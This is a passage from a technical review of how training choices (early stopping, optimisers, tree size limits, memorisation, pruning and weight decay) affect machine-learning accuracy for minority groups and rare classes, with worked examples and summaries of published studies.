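where Λ is the largest curvature of the total loss. In their one-parameter example, the minority's loss has 1% of the majority's weight and the step size is 0.01. Training takes about 525 steps to reach the stereotypical predictor and about 450 more to close 99% of the remaining gap.

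This limit does not depend on the minority's size, so it can be far too low. In the running example, learning 99% of the minority's effect takes a training time of 0.047, but the formula gives only 0.00046 because Λ is the curvature of the intercept. The theory shows that catching up takes extra time, but the amount has to be measured in experiments.

### How long the minority takes to catch up

In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues took the cars and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and removed most of the cars so that they made up about 3% of the data. They first trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on the majority (the trucks) alone, so nothing in this training led it to predict a car. They then continued training on all the data. The network took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the training data) to move from the stereotypical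 predictor to the representative one, although their weights differed by only 0.6% of their overall size.

They also compared stopping rules on the same data. From a random start, the network reached 99% overall accuracy after 100 epochs, but its loss on cars was still high. Cars made up 3% of the data, so a model can reach 99% overall while getting a third of them wrong. Reaching 99% accuracy on cars took 140 epochs from a random start and 600 from the stereotypical predictor, increases of 40% and 500% over the original 100. The 40% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary practice, since developers do not normally start from a model trained only on the majority.

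In other experiments, Bachoc and colleagues measured how much longer the small group took than the whole dataset to reach a given training accuracy. They call this the catch-up overcost. If the whole dataset reaches 90% after 20 epochs and the small group after 50, the overcost is 150%.

| Data and model | Small group | Share of data | Catch-up overcost at 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Satellite images, ResNet-18 | Bluish images | 3% | 45% |
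| Adult census data, TabNet | High-income women | 3% | 416% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class, 50 images | 0.1% | 292% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class, 500 images | 1.1% | 164% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class, 1,500 images | 3.2% | 113% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class, 4,000 images | 8.2% | 0% |

ResNet-18's accuracy on the 50-image class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. The low figure for satellite images may reflect how the groups were defined. Those groups were based on bluishness, which the network did not have to predict, whereas everyone in the Adult minority had the same label. The datasets and models also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

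The overcost depends heavily on the threshold. For the 50-image class, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% reduces ResNet-18's overcost from 292% to 61%, because the dataset as a whole takes much longer to reach 99%. A figure such as 416% is therefore not a general estimate of how much extra training a minority needs.

These accuracies are also measured on the training data, where a model can do well by memorising examples. Bachoc and colleagues also trained XGBoost, which builds a model by adding one decision tree after another, on the Adult data. As they added trees, training accuracy for high-income women rose from 55% to 85%. Their test accuracy rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stopped improving, while overall test accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.8%. Stopping very early would have harmed these women, but most of the later training didn't benefit them on new data. On CIFAR-10, however,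 the minority class caught up on the test images as well.

### When the minority gets worse first

The minority's error can even rise at the start of training before it falls. Suppose the intercept in the running example starts halfway between the two groups' averages, which makes predictions for the minority 5 points too low. The intercept quickly falls towards the majority's average, and the minority's error grows to about 9.4 points before the minority term begins to compensate.

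Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the minority initial drop. They trained a network on two classes with a 60-to-1 imbalance and tracked recall, the share of a class's members that the model identifies correctly. Within the first epoch, recall rose to 100% for the majority class and fell to zero for the minority class.

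Each class contributes its own gradient, and the model follows the sum. Let C be the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, and let α be the angle between them. A small step reduces the minority's loss only if

1 + C·cos α > 0.

With C = 1, this condition holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, C is roughly equal to the imbalance ratio. At C = 60, the condition fails when the gradients are more than about 91 degrees apart, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the minority's loss rise. The minority's loss starts to fall once the majority's gradient has shrunk enough.

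Francazi and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling the classes' gradients to the same length before adding them. When they computed each step on the full dataset, the drop disappeared. After about 200 epochs, the model had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Equal scaling did not prevent the drop under SGD. A batch contains few minority examples, so their average gradient often points in a poor direction, and scaling the gradient does not correct its direction. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class did prevent the drop. Short trial runs, which developers often use to choose a penalty strength or step size, may end while minority recall is still near zero.

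A misleading cue can produce the same pattern without any imbalance between classes. In Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, most birds appear against a matching background, and the minority are those that do not. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed a simplified model of very wide networks trained on data of this kind. If a fraction A of examples have a matching cue, their condition is

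(cue strength)·(2A − 1) > strength of the genuine feature.

When the cue is strong enough relative to the genuine feature, the model at first leans, on average, towards the wrong answer for every minority example and the right answer for every majority example. If the cue matches the label in 95% of examples, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the genuine feature. The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length, but when Fazla and Hashemi trained a real network on Waterbirds, the network also learned the background much faster than the bird.

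### When longer training favours the majority

Longer training does not always favour the minority. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied a linear classifier trained on two groups whose labels follow slightly different rules. Every training step used a new example, so over-fitting could not explain the results.

In the simplest version, the two groups have the same average inputs but different variances. Early in training, the model's error falls faster for the group with the higher variance, because its larger inputs produce larger gradients. With small steps, the group that ends up with the lower error is the one with the larger product of

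share of the data × standard deviation of its inputs.

Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the data and its inputs have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.2 for the majority. The minority leads at first, but the majority eventually overtakes it because its share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation is larger (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1).

Jain and colleagues found this crossing with the same values in a small neural network trained to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. They also found it on CIFAR-10 images, where a group of brighter images that made up 20% of the data led at first and then fell behind. Changing the groups' shares of the CIFAR-10 data hardly affected the error curves until near the end of training.

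The curves can cross twice if the groups also differ in their mix of labels. The model then first favours a large, uniform group whose members mostly have the same label, then the group with the higher variance, and finally the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation.

These results are consistent with the running example, in which longer training steadily closes the gap because the minority has its own coefficient and the model can eventually fit both groups. In the simplest version of Jain and colleagues' setup, the groups share every coefficient and group membership cannot be inferred from the inputs, so the model cannot fit both groups fully. More training brings it closer to the coefficients that minimise the average loss, which often favour the larger group. Before extending training to help a minority, a developer therefore needs to know whether the model can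 represent that group's pattern separately.

### Why sign-based optimisers learn rare classes faster

Ordinary gradient descent learns rare patterns slowly because their gradients are small. Sign descent moves every coefficient by the same amount in the direction that reduces the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. In the running example, 100 steps of 0.1 would raise b from 0 to 10 whether the group had 100 members or 5,000. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, behaves somewhat similarly because it divides a running average of each coefficient's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size.

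Yadav, Xie and Li (2025, revised 2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, analysed this difference in a simple language model that has one score for each word and learns only how often each word occurs. The true frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. The gradient for each word's score is the model's probability for the word minus its true frequency.

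With 10,000 words and equal starting probabilities, the rarest word's first update under gradient descent is about 1,100 times smaller than the most common word's. Its score has to change only about an eighth as much in total (about 1.0, compared with 8.2).

Yadav and colleagues proved that, for a fixed and sufficiently small target error, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the number of words, d, if its step size does not depend on d. For sign descent, the number of steps grows only about as fast as (log d)². They also trained a small transformer on newspaper text. SGD left the loss on rare words high, while the sign-based version reduced it for both common and rare words.

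Sign descent's advantage over SGD depends on large batches. Most small batches don't contain a given rare word, and each of those batches lowers the word's score slightly. The occasional batch that contains the word raises its score by much more. SGD balances the many small decreases against the few large increases, but sign updates make every change the same size, so the score can drift too low. With 10,000 words, sign descent had a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and a lower loss at 32,768. Yadav and colleagues' proof does not cover Adam, and they call explaining Adam's advantage an open problem.

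For the 50-image class, the overcost was higher with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, than with SGD in four of the five networks that Bachoc and colleagues trained with both optimisers. ResNet-18's overcost, for example, was 465% with AdamW and 292% with SGD. But the overcost is relative to the time that the whole dataset takes, and AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner, so a model can learn the minority in fewer epochs and still have a higher overcost. The comparison also does not isolate the optimiser, because the AdamW runs used weight decay and a changing step size, which the SGD runs did not.

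*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier work, derived limits on how long training stays in the region where it serves the majority regardless of what the minority's data look like. These limits depend less on the minority's size under sign descent than under ordinary gradient descent. Experiments with AdamW and Muon, another recent optimiser, suggested similar advantages over SGD on language, tabular and image tasks.

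Faster learning of rare classes does not ensure a smaller gap between demographic groups on new data. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), models trained on CelebA with SGD tended to be more accurate and have smaller accuracy gaps than those trained with Adam. On Fitz17k, a set of skin-condition photographs, Adam performed better overall, with competitive fairness scores. Across the datasets, the choice of optimiser affected accuracy and fairness more consistently than model size or batch size did.

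## Limited capacity: small trees, small networks and pruning

Limiting a model's capacity may prevent it from learning a rare pattern at all, whereas ridge and early stopping usually let it learn the pattern in part. For example, a tree with too few leaves to separate the minority has to give them the same predictions as everyone else.

### How a leaf limit excludes a small group

A regression tree sorts people into leaves with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Its prediction for each person is the average outcome in that person's leaf. The usual training algorithm is greedy, and when the number of leaves is capped, it typically makes whichever available split most reduces the sum of squared errors. If a split separates a fraction q of n people from the rest, and the averages of the two parts differ by d, the sum falls by

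n·q·(1 − q)·d² = m·d².

In the running example, splitting off the 1% minority reduces the sum by 99 × 10², or 9,900. Suppose that half the population lives in the city and half in the country, that the averages of the two halves differ by 2.5 points, and that the minority is spread evenly between them. Splitting city from country reduces the sum by 2,500 × 2.5², or 15,625. A tree with only two leaves will therefore separate city from country, and its predictions for the minority will still be 9.9 points too low on average. For the tree to split off the minority first, the minority would have to differ by about 12.6 points instead of 10, or have about 159 members instead of 100.

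After the city-country split, the minority is harder to separate. Each half contains only 50 minority members, so splitting them off reduces the sum by 4,950 in each half. The tree needs both splits, and so four leaves in all, to separate the whole minority. Within each half, the tree would choose a split into two equal parts first if their averages differed by more than 2 points. Collecting more data does not change this order, since doubling the population doubles the gain from every split.

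A tree doesn't shrink the effects it includes, so once the minority has its own leaves, the average prediction for that group matches its average outcome in the training data.

### Leaf size, leaf costs and boosting

Many developers set a minimum leaf size instead of a maximum number of leaves. If the minimum is 150, the 100 minority members cannot form a leaf of their own, however much they differ from everyone else. The algorithm may split on a proxy instead. In the earlier example of a district with 80 minority and 120 majority members, a leaf for the district would predict 4 points above the majority's average. Predictions would be 6 points too low for the minority members in the district and 4 points too high for their majority neighbours. The split would barely improve predictions for the 20 minority members elsewhere.

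The order of the splits matters too. With a minimum leaf size of 60, the tree can give the minority its own leaf if it splits by group first, but not if it splits city from country first, because each half then has only 50 minority members.

Developers can also set a penalty, c, for each extra leaf and keep a split only if m·d² is greater than c. The tree then keeps only differences larger than √(c/m). With c = 12,000, this threshold is 11 points for the 1% minority and 2.2 points for two equal halves, a ratio of 5 to 1. The lasso's threshold is λ/m, which gives a ratio of 25 to 1, so a leaf penalty is less severe on rare groups than the lasso is.

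A penalty meant only to exclude noise would also be far below 12,000. If individual outcomes have a variance of 100, a meaningless split reduces the sum of squared errors by about 100 on average, and even the best of a thousand unrelated ones would typically reduce it by little more than 1,000. The minority's reduction of 9,900 would easily exceed such a penalty. A cap on the number of leaves is more dangerous for the minority, since it can exclude a real pattern just because larger groups have patterns too.

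XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and it has its own λ. With half the squared error as the loss, a new tree gives each leaf the value

(sum of the leaf's residuals)/(number of members + λ).

This multiplies the leaf's average residual by members/(members + λ), which is the ridge formula with the leaf's size in place of m. For a leaf of 100 people, the default λ of 1 keeps 99% of that average, and a λ of 100 keeps half.

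Later trees make up much of the shortfall. Suppose every tree separates the minority and XGBoost multiplies each tree's contribution by 0.3, its default. With λ = 100, ten trees learn about 80% of the minority's effect and 97% of an effect that 5,000 people share. In boosting, λ therefore mainly delays learning about small groups, and the harm lasts only if training stops too soon.

For yes-or-no outcomes, each person counts in the formula as p·(1 − p) instead of 1, where p is the current predicted probability. If p is 10%, a hundred people count as 9, and λ = 10 cuts their first correction by more than half.

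### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that simple rules can reduce fairness even when nobody has to estimate anything. In their model, an organisation ranks applicants and admits the top fraction. Each applicant has a true value that depends on their features but not on their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is always larger at feature combinations with higher values.

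A simple rule sorts applicants into cells and ranks each applicant by their cell's average value. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, like a leaf of a decision tree. The proof also assumes that at least one cell mixes applicants with different values and that no two sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge an admission rule by the average value of the applicants it admits and by the share of them who are disadvantaged. They prove that for every simple rule there is another rule that is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

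One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how this works. Each group has 5,000 applicants. Applicants with both strong grades and a strong essay have a value of 1, and everyone else has a value close to 0. In the advantaged group, 90% have strong grades and, independently, 80% have strong essays, compared with 10% and 20% in the disadvantaged group. So 3,600 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants have both.

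A rule that uses only grades puts 4,500 advantaged and 500 disadvantaged applicants in its top cell, where the average value is 0.74. A better rule ranks the 100 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first. With 100 places, the average value of those admitted rises from 0.74 to 1, and the disadvantaged share rises from 10% to 100%.

Ignoring essays also gives the organisation a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with strong grades, 80% of the advantaged group have strong essays, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. An organisation that cared only about value, and knew applicants' groups but not their essays, would rank the advantaged applicants first. With 3,700 places, it would admit no disadvantaged applicants. If it could see the essays, knowing the group would not improve its choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any rule that ignores group membership and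 mixes applicants of different values creates this incentive.

The theorem does not show that the most complex model is the fairest. With 3,700 places, a perfect ranking would admit exactly the applicants with a value of 1, and 100 of them (2.7%) are disadvantaged, while the grades-only rule would admit about 370 disadvantaged applicants. The rule that improves on the grades-only rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

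The theorem's assumptions also limit how far it applies to regularisation. The cell averages are assumed to be known exactly, so over-fitting, the usual reason to keep a model simple, cannot occur. A "disadvantaged" group need not be small, and equity is measured as a share of places, not an error rate. The theorem does not cover the minority in the running example, because membership of that group itself changes the expected outcome.

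An experiment in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that, on US income data, decision trees with a maximum depth of 1 or 2 were less unfair than deeper trees, and that unfairness levelled off once the trees were complex enough. The experiment measured unfairness by how well a second model could infer a person's group from each feature's contribution to the prediction. A model that predicted the same income for everyone would score as perfectly fair on this measure, however wrong its predictions were for a minority group.

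### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

A minimum leaf size stops a tree from fitting a single unusual person. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on many datasets a model has to fit such examples to be as accurate as possible.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles. Many of these subpopulations will have just one example in the training set. Some are so rare that they will almost never appear again, but others have a frequency of around 1/n and together make up a substantial part of new data. One example is not enough to tell which kind of subpopulation it comes from, so a model that ignores all single examples also ignores the useful ones.

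His measure of memorisation compares two probabilities: that the model gives an example its recorded label after training with that example, and that it does so after training without it. The difference is the example's memorisation score. For data without label errors, he proved that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set:

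τ = E[α²·(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α·(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is a subpopulation's frequency and E is the average over the possible frequencies. If 50,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law and the training set has 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and failing to fit the single examples adds about 7 percentage points.

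Feldman then compared two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations of its own. The larger group has 50,000 training examples and the smaller has 10,000. Limiting memorisation scores to 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller. Even without the limit, the best possible error is 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller, so most of the gap comes from the shortage of data, and the limit adds about 2 points. The limit also lowers accuracy more for more varied groups. A group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 subpopulations loses about 3.1 points.

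Differentially private training strictly limits memorisation by restricting how much any one person's record can change the model. Feldman cites experiments in which it reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups.

Some direct evidence supports the argument. Feldman reports that in later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

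But Feldman's calculations assume that the labels of one subpopulation reveal nothing about those of another. In practice, general patterns often hold across subpopulations, and a model then needs to memorise less about a small group. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets, and memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

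### Networks with less room to bend

Most units in a standard image network are ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU lets the network add another bend to the boundary between classes. Developers sometimes replace some ReLUs with linear units, which add no bends, to speed up calculations on encrypted data.

Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024), in *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*, trained two small networks from scratch on data with a curved boundary between a large and a small class. Replacing half the ReLUs in one network reduced overall accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%, but accuracy on the small class fell from 93% to 88% because the straighter boundary cut further into that class's region. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy for the largest age group hardly changed as they replaced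 more ReLUs, while smaller groups lost much more. Extra capacity does not guarantee accuracy for small groups, though, since very large networks can fit every training example and still be inaccurate for those groups on new data.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), another limit on capacity, does not seem to have this effect. It fine-tunes a large model by keeping the original weights fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 8, this trains about 2% as many numbers as updating a 768-by-768 matrix in full. *FairLoRA* (Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three vision models and found no systematic harm to particular groups, even at the lowest rank tested. A likely reason is that the original model keeps everything it learned in pre-training, so a low rank limits only what fine-tuning can add.

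### What pruned networks get wrong

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually those closest to zero, so the network needs less memory and computation. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned networks during training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

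| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit weights (dynamic range) | 76.1% | 144 |

At the study's 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would differ by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak evidence. The result for 90% pruning is much stronger. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. However, ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so this experiment shows only that pruning affects classes unevenly, not that it harms small classes.

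The last row of the table is for quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the harm from quantisation is less uneven than the harm from pruning. But quantisation also reduced accuracy less than heavy pruning did, and the difference in unevenness was small when compared with 50% pruning, which had a similar overall accuracy.

They also looked for individual images on which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of ImageNet's test images, and the unpruned networks classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly. When 85 people reviewed a selection of images, they found wrong or inadequate labels on 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, and several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. Some of what pruning removes is therefore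 noise that a model is better without.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied how pruning affects demographic groups, using networks that detect blond hair in CelebA. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The next table converts the relative changes they report into error rates.

| Group | Total error, before → after | Blond people missed | Others labelled blond |
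|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 63% → 68% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 19% → 27% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 21% → 29% | 2.6% → 2.7% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 24% → 33% | 3.2% → 4.3% |

The paper concludes that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare attributes to preserve overall performance. In its main example, the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled people as blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. But these are increases of only about 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, and total error rose by about a quarter for both groups. The networks also lost more accuracy on blond women than on blond men, even though blond women are about 16 times as common in the training data.

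The age groups fit the paper's conclusion better. Older people make up roughly a quarter of the images, and their total error rose by 36%, compared with 21% for younger people. The networks also missed more blond people in every group, as one would expect if pruning mainly harms the rarer class.

Better pruning methods can avoid much of the harm. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh trained networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network and trained for longer, whereas Hooker and colleagues had pruned each layer by the same proportion. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% with 98% of the weights removed, so pruning acted as useful regularisation.

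Their main measure was bias amplification. Even before pruning, the share of men among the people whom the networks labelled as having a double chin was about 5 percentage points higher than the true share. Across attributes, bias amplification hardly changed until 90% of the weights had been pruned. It rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and more clearly after that.

Iofinova and colleagues also calculated an equivalent of the underestimation score for the less common value of each attribute. The average score fell from 0.90 in the unpruned networks to 0.81 in networks with 99.5% of their weights removed, although the pruned networks were still more accurate. Pruning shifted predictions towards the more common value, as a penalty does in logistic regression.

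The effect of pruning also depends on the task. Pruning had little effect on bias amplification in networks trained to predict a single attribute, but even without pruning, these networks amplified bias about as much as the most heavily pruned networks trained to predict 40 attributes.

### Gradients and distance from the boundary

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, tried to explain why pruning affects some groups more than others. They derived an upper limit on the loss that pruning adds for a group:

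added loss ≤ G·Δ + ½·H·Δ² + a term of order Δ³.

Δ is the distance between the network's weights before and after pruning, and is the same for every group. G is the length of the group's average gradient in the unpruned network, and H is the largest curvature of the group's loss.

A small group tends to have a large G. At the minimum of the average loss, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, add up to zero. If there are only two groups and one makes up 1% of the data, its gradient must be 99 times as long as the other's, unless both are zero. With three or more groups, a smaller group need not have a longer gradient. If the network fits every group perfectly, all the gradients are zero, so G can't explain differences between the groups.

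H depends partly on how close the group's predictions are to the decision boundary. Each person contributes in proportion to p·(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A small change in the weights can reverse a decision near 50%, so pruning can harm a group more when the network is unsure about its members.

Tran and colleagues tested these ideas by pruning networks that predicted ethnicity from the face photographs in UTKFace. The largest group, White, made up 42% of the data and had small gradients. Its accuracy held steady or rose as they pruned more weights. The smallest group, labelled "Others", made up 7% and had larger gradients, and its accuracy fell sharply.

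However, a high upper limit allows a large loss but does not guarantee one. In another of their experiments, a small network predicted ethnicity, and the accuracy gap between the age groups it classified most and least accurately fell from 17.9 percentage points with 30% of the weights pruned to 13.4 points with 90% pruned. The limit also comes from an approximation that is most reliable for small changes in the weights, and heavy pruning may not be a small change.

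### Language and speech models

Recent work on language models suggests that which weights a pruning method removes matters as much for fairness as how many it removes. In *Less Is More?*, Huang and Fayek (2025) tested three pruning methods on three language models that summarise opinions. The choice of method affected fairness more than the choice of calibration data, the sample text that helps decide which weights to remove. Their own method, which removes weights that matter little for processing the input but strongly influence the output, maintained or improved fairness compared with existing methods.

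*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changes what the pruning algorithm is designed to preserve by adding a term based on the differences between paired inputs. Across nine language models, this improved results on two tests of stereotyped answers without reducing accuracy on other tasks. But stereotyping and under-fitting are different problems, so a model could give fewer stereotyped answers while making more errors on text by or about a small group.

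Reviews of the older language-model studies give conflicting accounts of the findings. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that a 2023 comparison by Ramesh and colleagues found that all compression techniques make language models less fair. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that the same comparison found that the effect depends on the model and the method.

Results for speech are also mixed. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, cites a study of keyword detection on small devices in which pruning more than half of a model's weights could sharply widen the accuracy gap between female and male speakers. It also cites a study of general-purpose speech models in which removing whole rows of weights reduced bias more consistently than other methods did. The survey's explanation is that a smaller model has less room for rare patterns, but also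 less room for the demographic cues that lead to unfair predictions.

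## Weight decay in deep networks: rare classes and rare words

Weight decay can completely remove a rare pattern from a deep network even though, unlike pruning, it has no rule for setting weights to zero. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Under ordinary gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which in a linear model shrinks effects without removing them.

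### When an effect is a product of weights

A signal in a deep network passes through several layers, so its effect on the output depends on the product of the weights along its path. Suppose that the minority term b in the running example is the product of two weights, u and v. The L2 penalty is then (λ/2)·(u² + v²). Because (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

u² + v² ≥ 2·|u·v|,

and the two sides are equal when u and v have the same size. The cheapest way to produce an effect b therefore costs λ·|b|, which is the L1 penalty. As with the lasso, the effect loses λ/m, and it disappears if the true difference is smaller than that.

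The table shows what happens to a 10-point effect in the population of 10,000 when λ is 100.

| Group's share | Members | Effect left with one weight | Effect left with a product of two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

Every group except the smallest keeps more of its effect with two weights than with one. Depth therefore helps preserve effects that are large or common, but it makes weight decay remove those that are both small and rare.

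The same threshold appears during training. If u and v start small and equal, fitting the data increases each weight at a rate of about m·d times its size, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate of λ times its size. For the minority of 100, m·d is 990, so the weights grow. For a group of ten, m·d is 99.9, just below λ, so the weights shrink to zero.

With three weights in the product, the minimum penalty becomes (3λ/2)·|b|^(2/3), which rises most steeply near zero. As a group gets smaller, its estimated effect therefore jumps to zero instead of shrinking there gradually. At λ = 100, a group of 12 people would keep 5.2 of its 10 points, while a group of 11 would keep none.

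These calculations assume that the rare pattern has its own weights. Real networks use the same weights for many patterns, so fitting a rare pattern that resembles a common one may add little to the weight-decay penalty.

### Weak directions disappear first

The weights between two layers form a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, or directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of directions with nonzero strength.

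Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, use a matrix version of the argument about products. If two matrices W and H have the product Z, the smallest possible value of the penalty (λ_W/2)·‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)·‖H‖² is

√(λ_W·λ_H) · (sum of the singular values of Z),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. An L2 penalty on the two matrices therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the strengths of the directions in their product. In the simplest case, it subtracts the same amount from every strength and sets the weakest to zero. A direction that only a few examples need tends to be weak, so it is likely to be among the first to go.

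Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, observed that networks' weight matrices tended towards low rank in image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Stronger weight decay lowered the matrices' effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry substantial strength. Moderate decay could improve performance on new data, but too much made the weights collapse. When Yunis removed the weaker half of the directions from almost every matrix after training, the networks performed nearly as well as before.

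That last result is an average over all examples, and Yunis did not check whether the remaining errors fell on rare classes. The thesis suggests that a language model may have to memorise rare words, in which case a low-rank solution may be impossible.

### Minority collapse

The last layer of a classifier has one set of output weights for each class. It computes each class's score by multiplying that class's weights by the features that the earlier layers extracted from the input. If two classes have identical weights, they receive identical scores, and the network cannot tell them apart.

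Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that severe imbalance would cause this. They simplified the network by letting each training example have whatever features suited it best, within a limit on their overall size. They divided the classes into common and rare, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one. As R grew, the output weights of the rare classes moved closer together, and at a finite value of R they became the same. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They found the finite threshold numerically, and proved only that the weights converge as R tends to infinity.

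Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived an exact threshold for a similar model that uses squared error and no intercepts. Let n be the total number of examples, n_k the number in class k, and λ_W and λ_H the penalties on the output weights and the features. The loss is an average over examples. With

a = n²·λ_W·λ_H,

the score that the best solution gives to the correct class, on that class's own training examples, is

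1 − √(a/n_k) if n_k is greater than a, and 0 otherwise.

A perfect score would be 1. If a is 100, a class with 10,000 examples scores 0.9, a class with 400 scores 0.5, and a class with 100 or fewer scores 0, because its features and output weights are all zero. With a second layer of weights after the features, the drop to 0 is abrupt, as it was with three weights in the running example. The score is 0.5 just above the threshold and 0 just below it.

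Since a depends on the total number of examples, adding more examples of common classes can remove a rare class from the model even if the rare class's own examples have not changed. The formula probably exaggerates this effect because the simplified model penalises each example's features separately, whereas in a real network all the examples share the weights that produce their features.

Hong and Ling proved that the same threshold applies to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. Under this loss, the rare classes first merge with one another, but the network can still separate them as a group from the common classes until the penalty becomes stronger.

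Hong and Ling tested the threshold by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 images in each of five classes and 100 in each of the other five. The theory predicted minority collapse when √(λ_W·λ_H) reached 0.0033, and the network collapsed at that value. In a second test, with this quantity fixed at 0.005, the theory predicted collapse once the common classes had about 300 images each, only three times as many as the rare ones, which matched the experiment. However, they had adapted the training to fit the theory by penalising the features directly and switching off ordinary weight decay. Their penalty on the output weights in the second test was 0.05, a hundred times the usual weight decay in Fang and colleagues' experiments. The theory was less accurate for the collapse of all ten classes, which happened at a weaker penalty than predicted.

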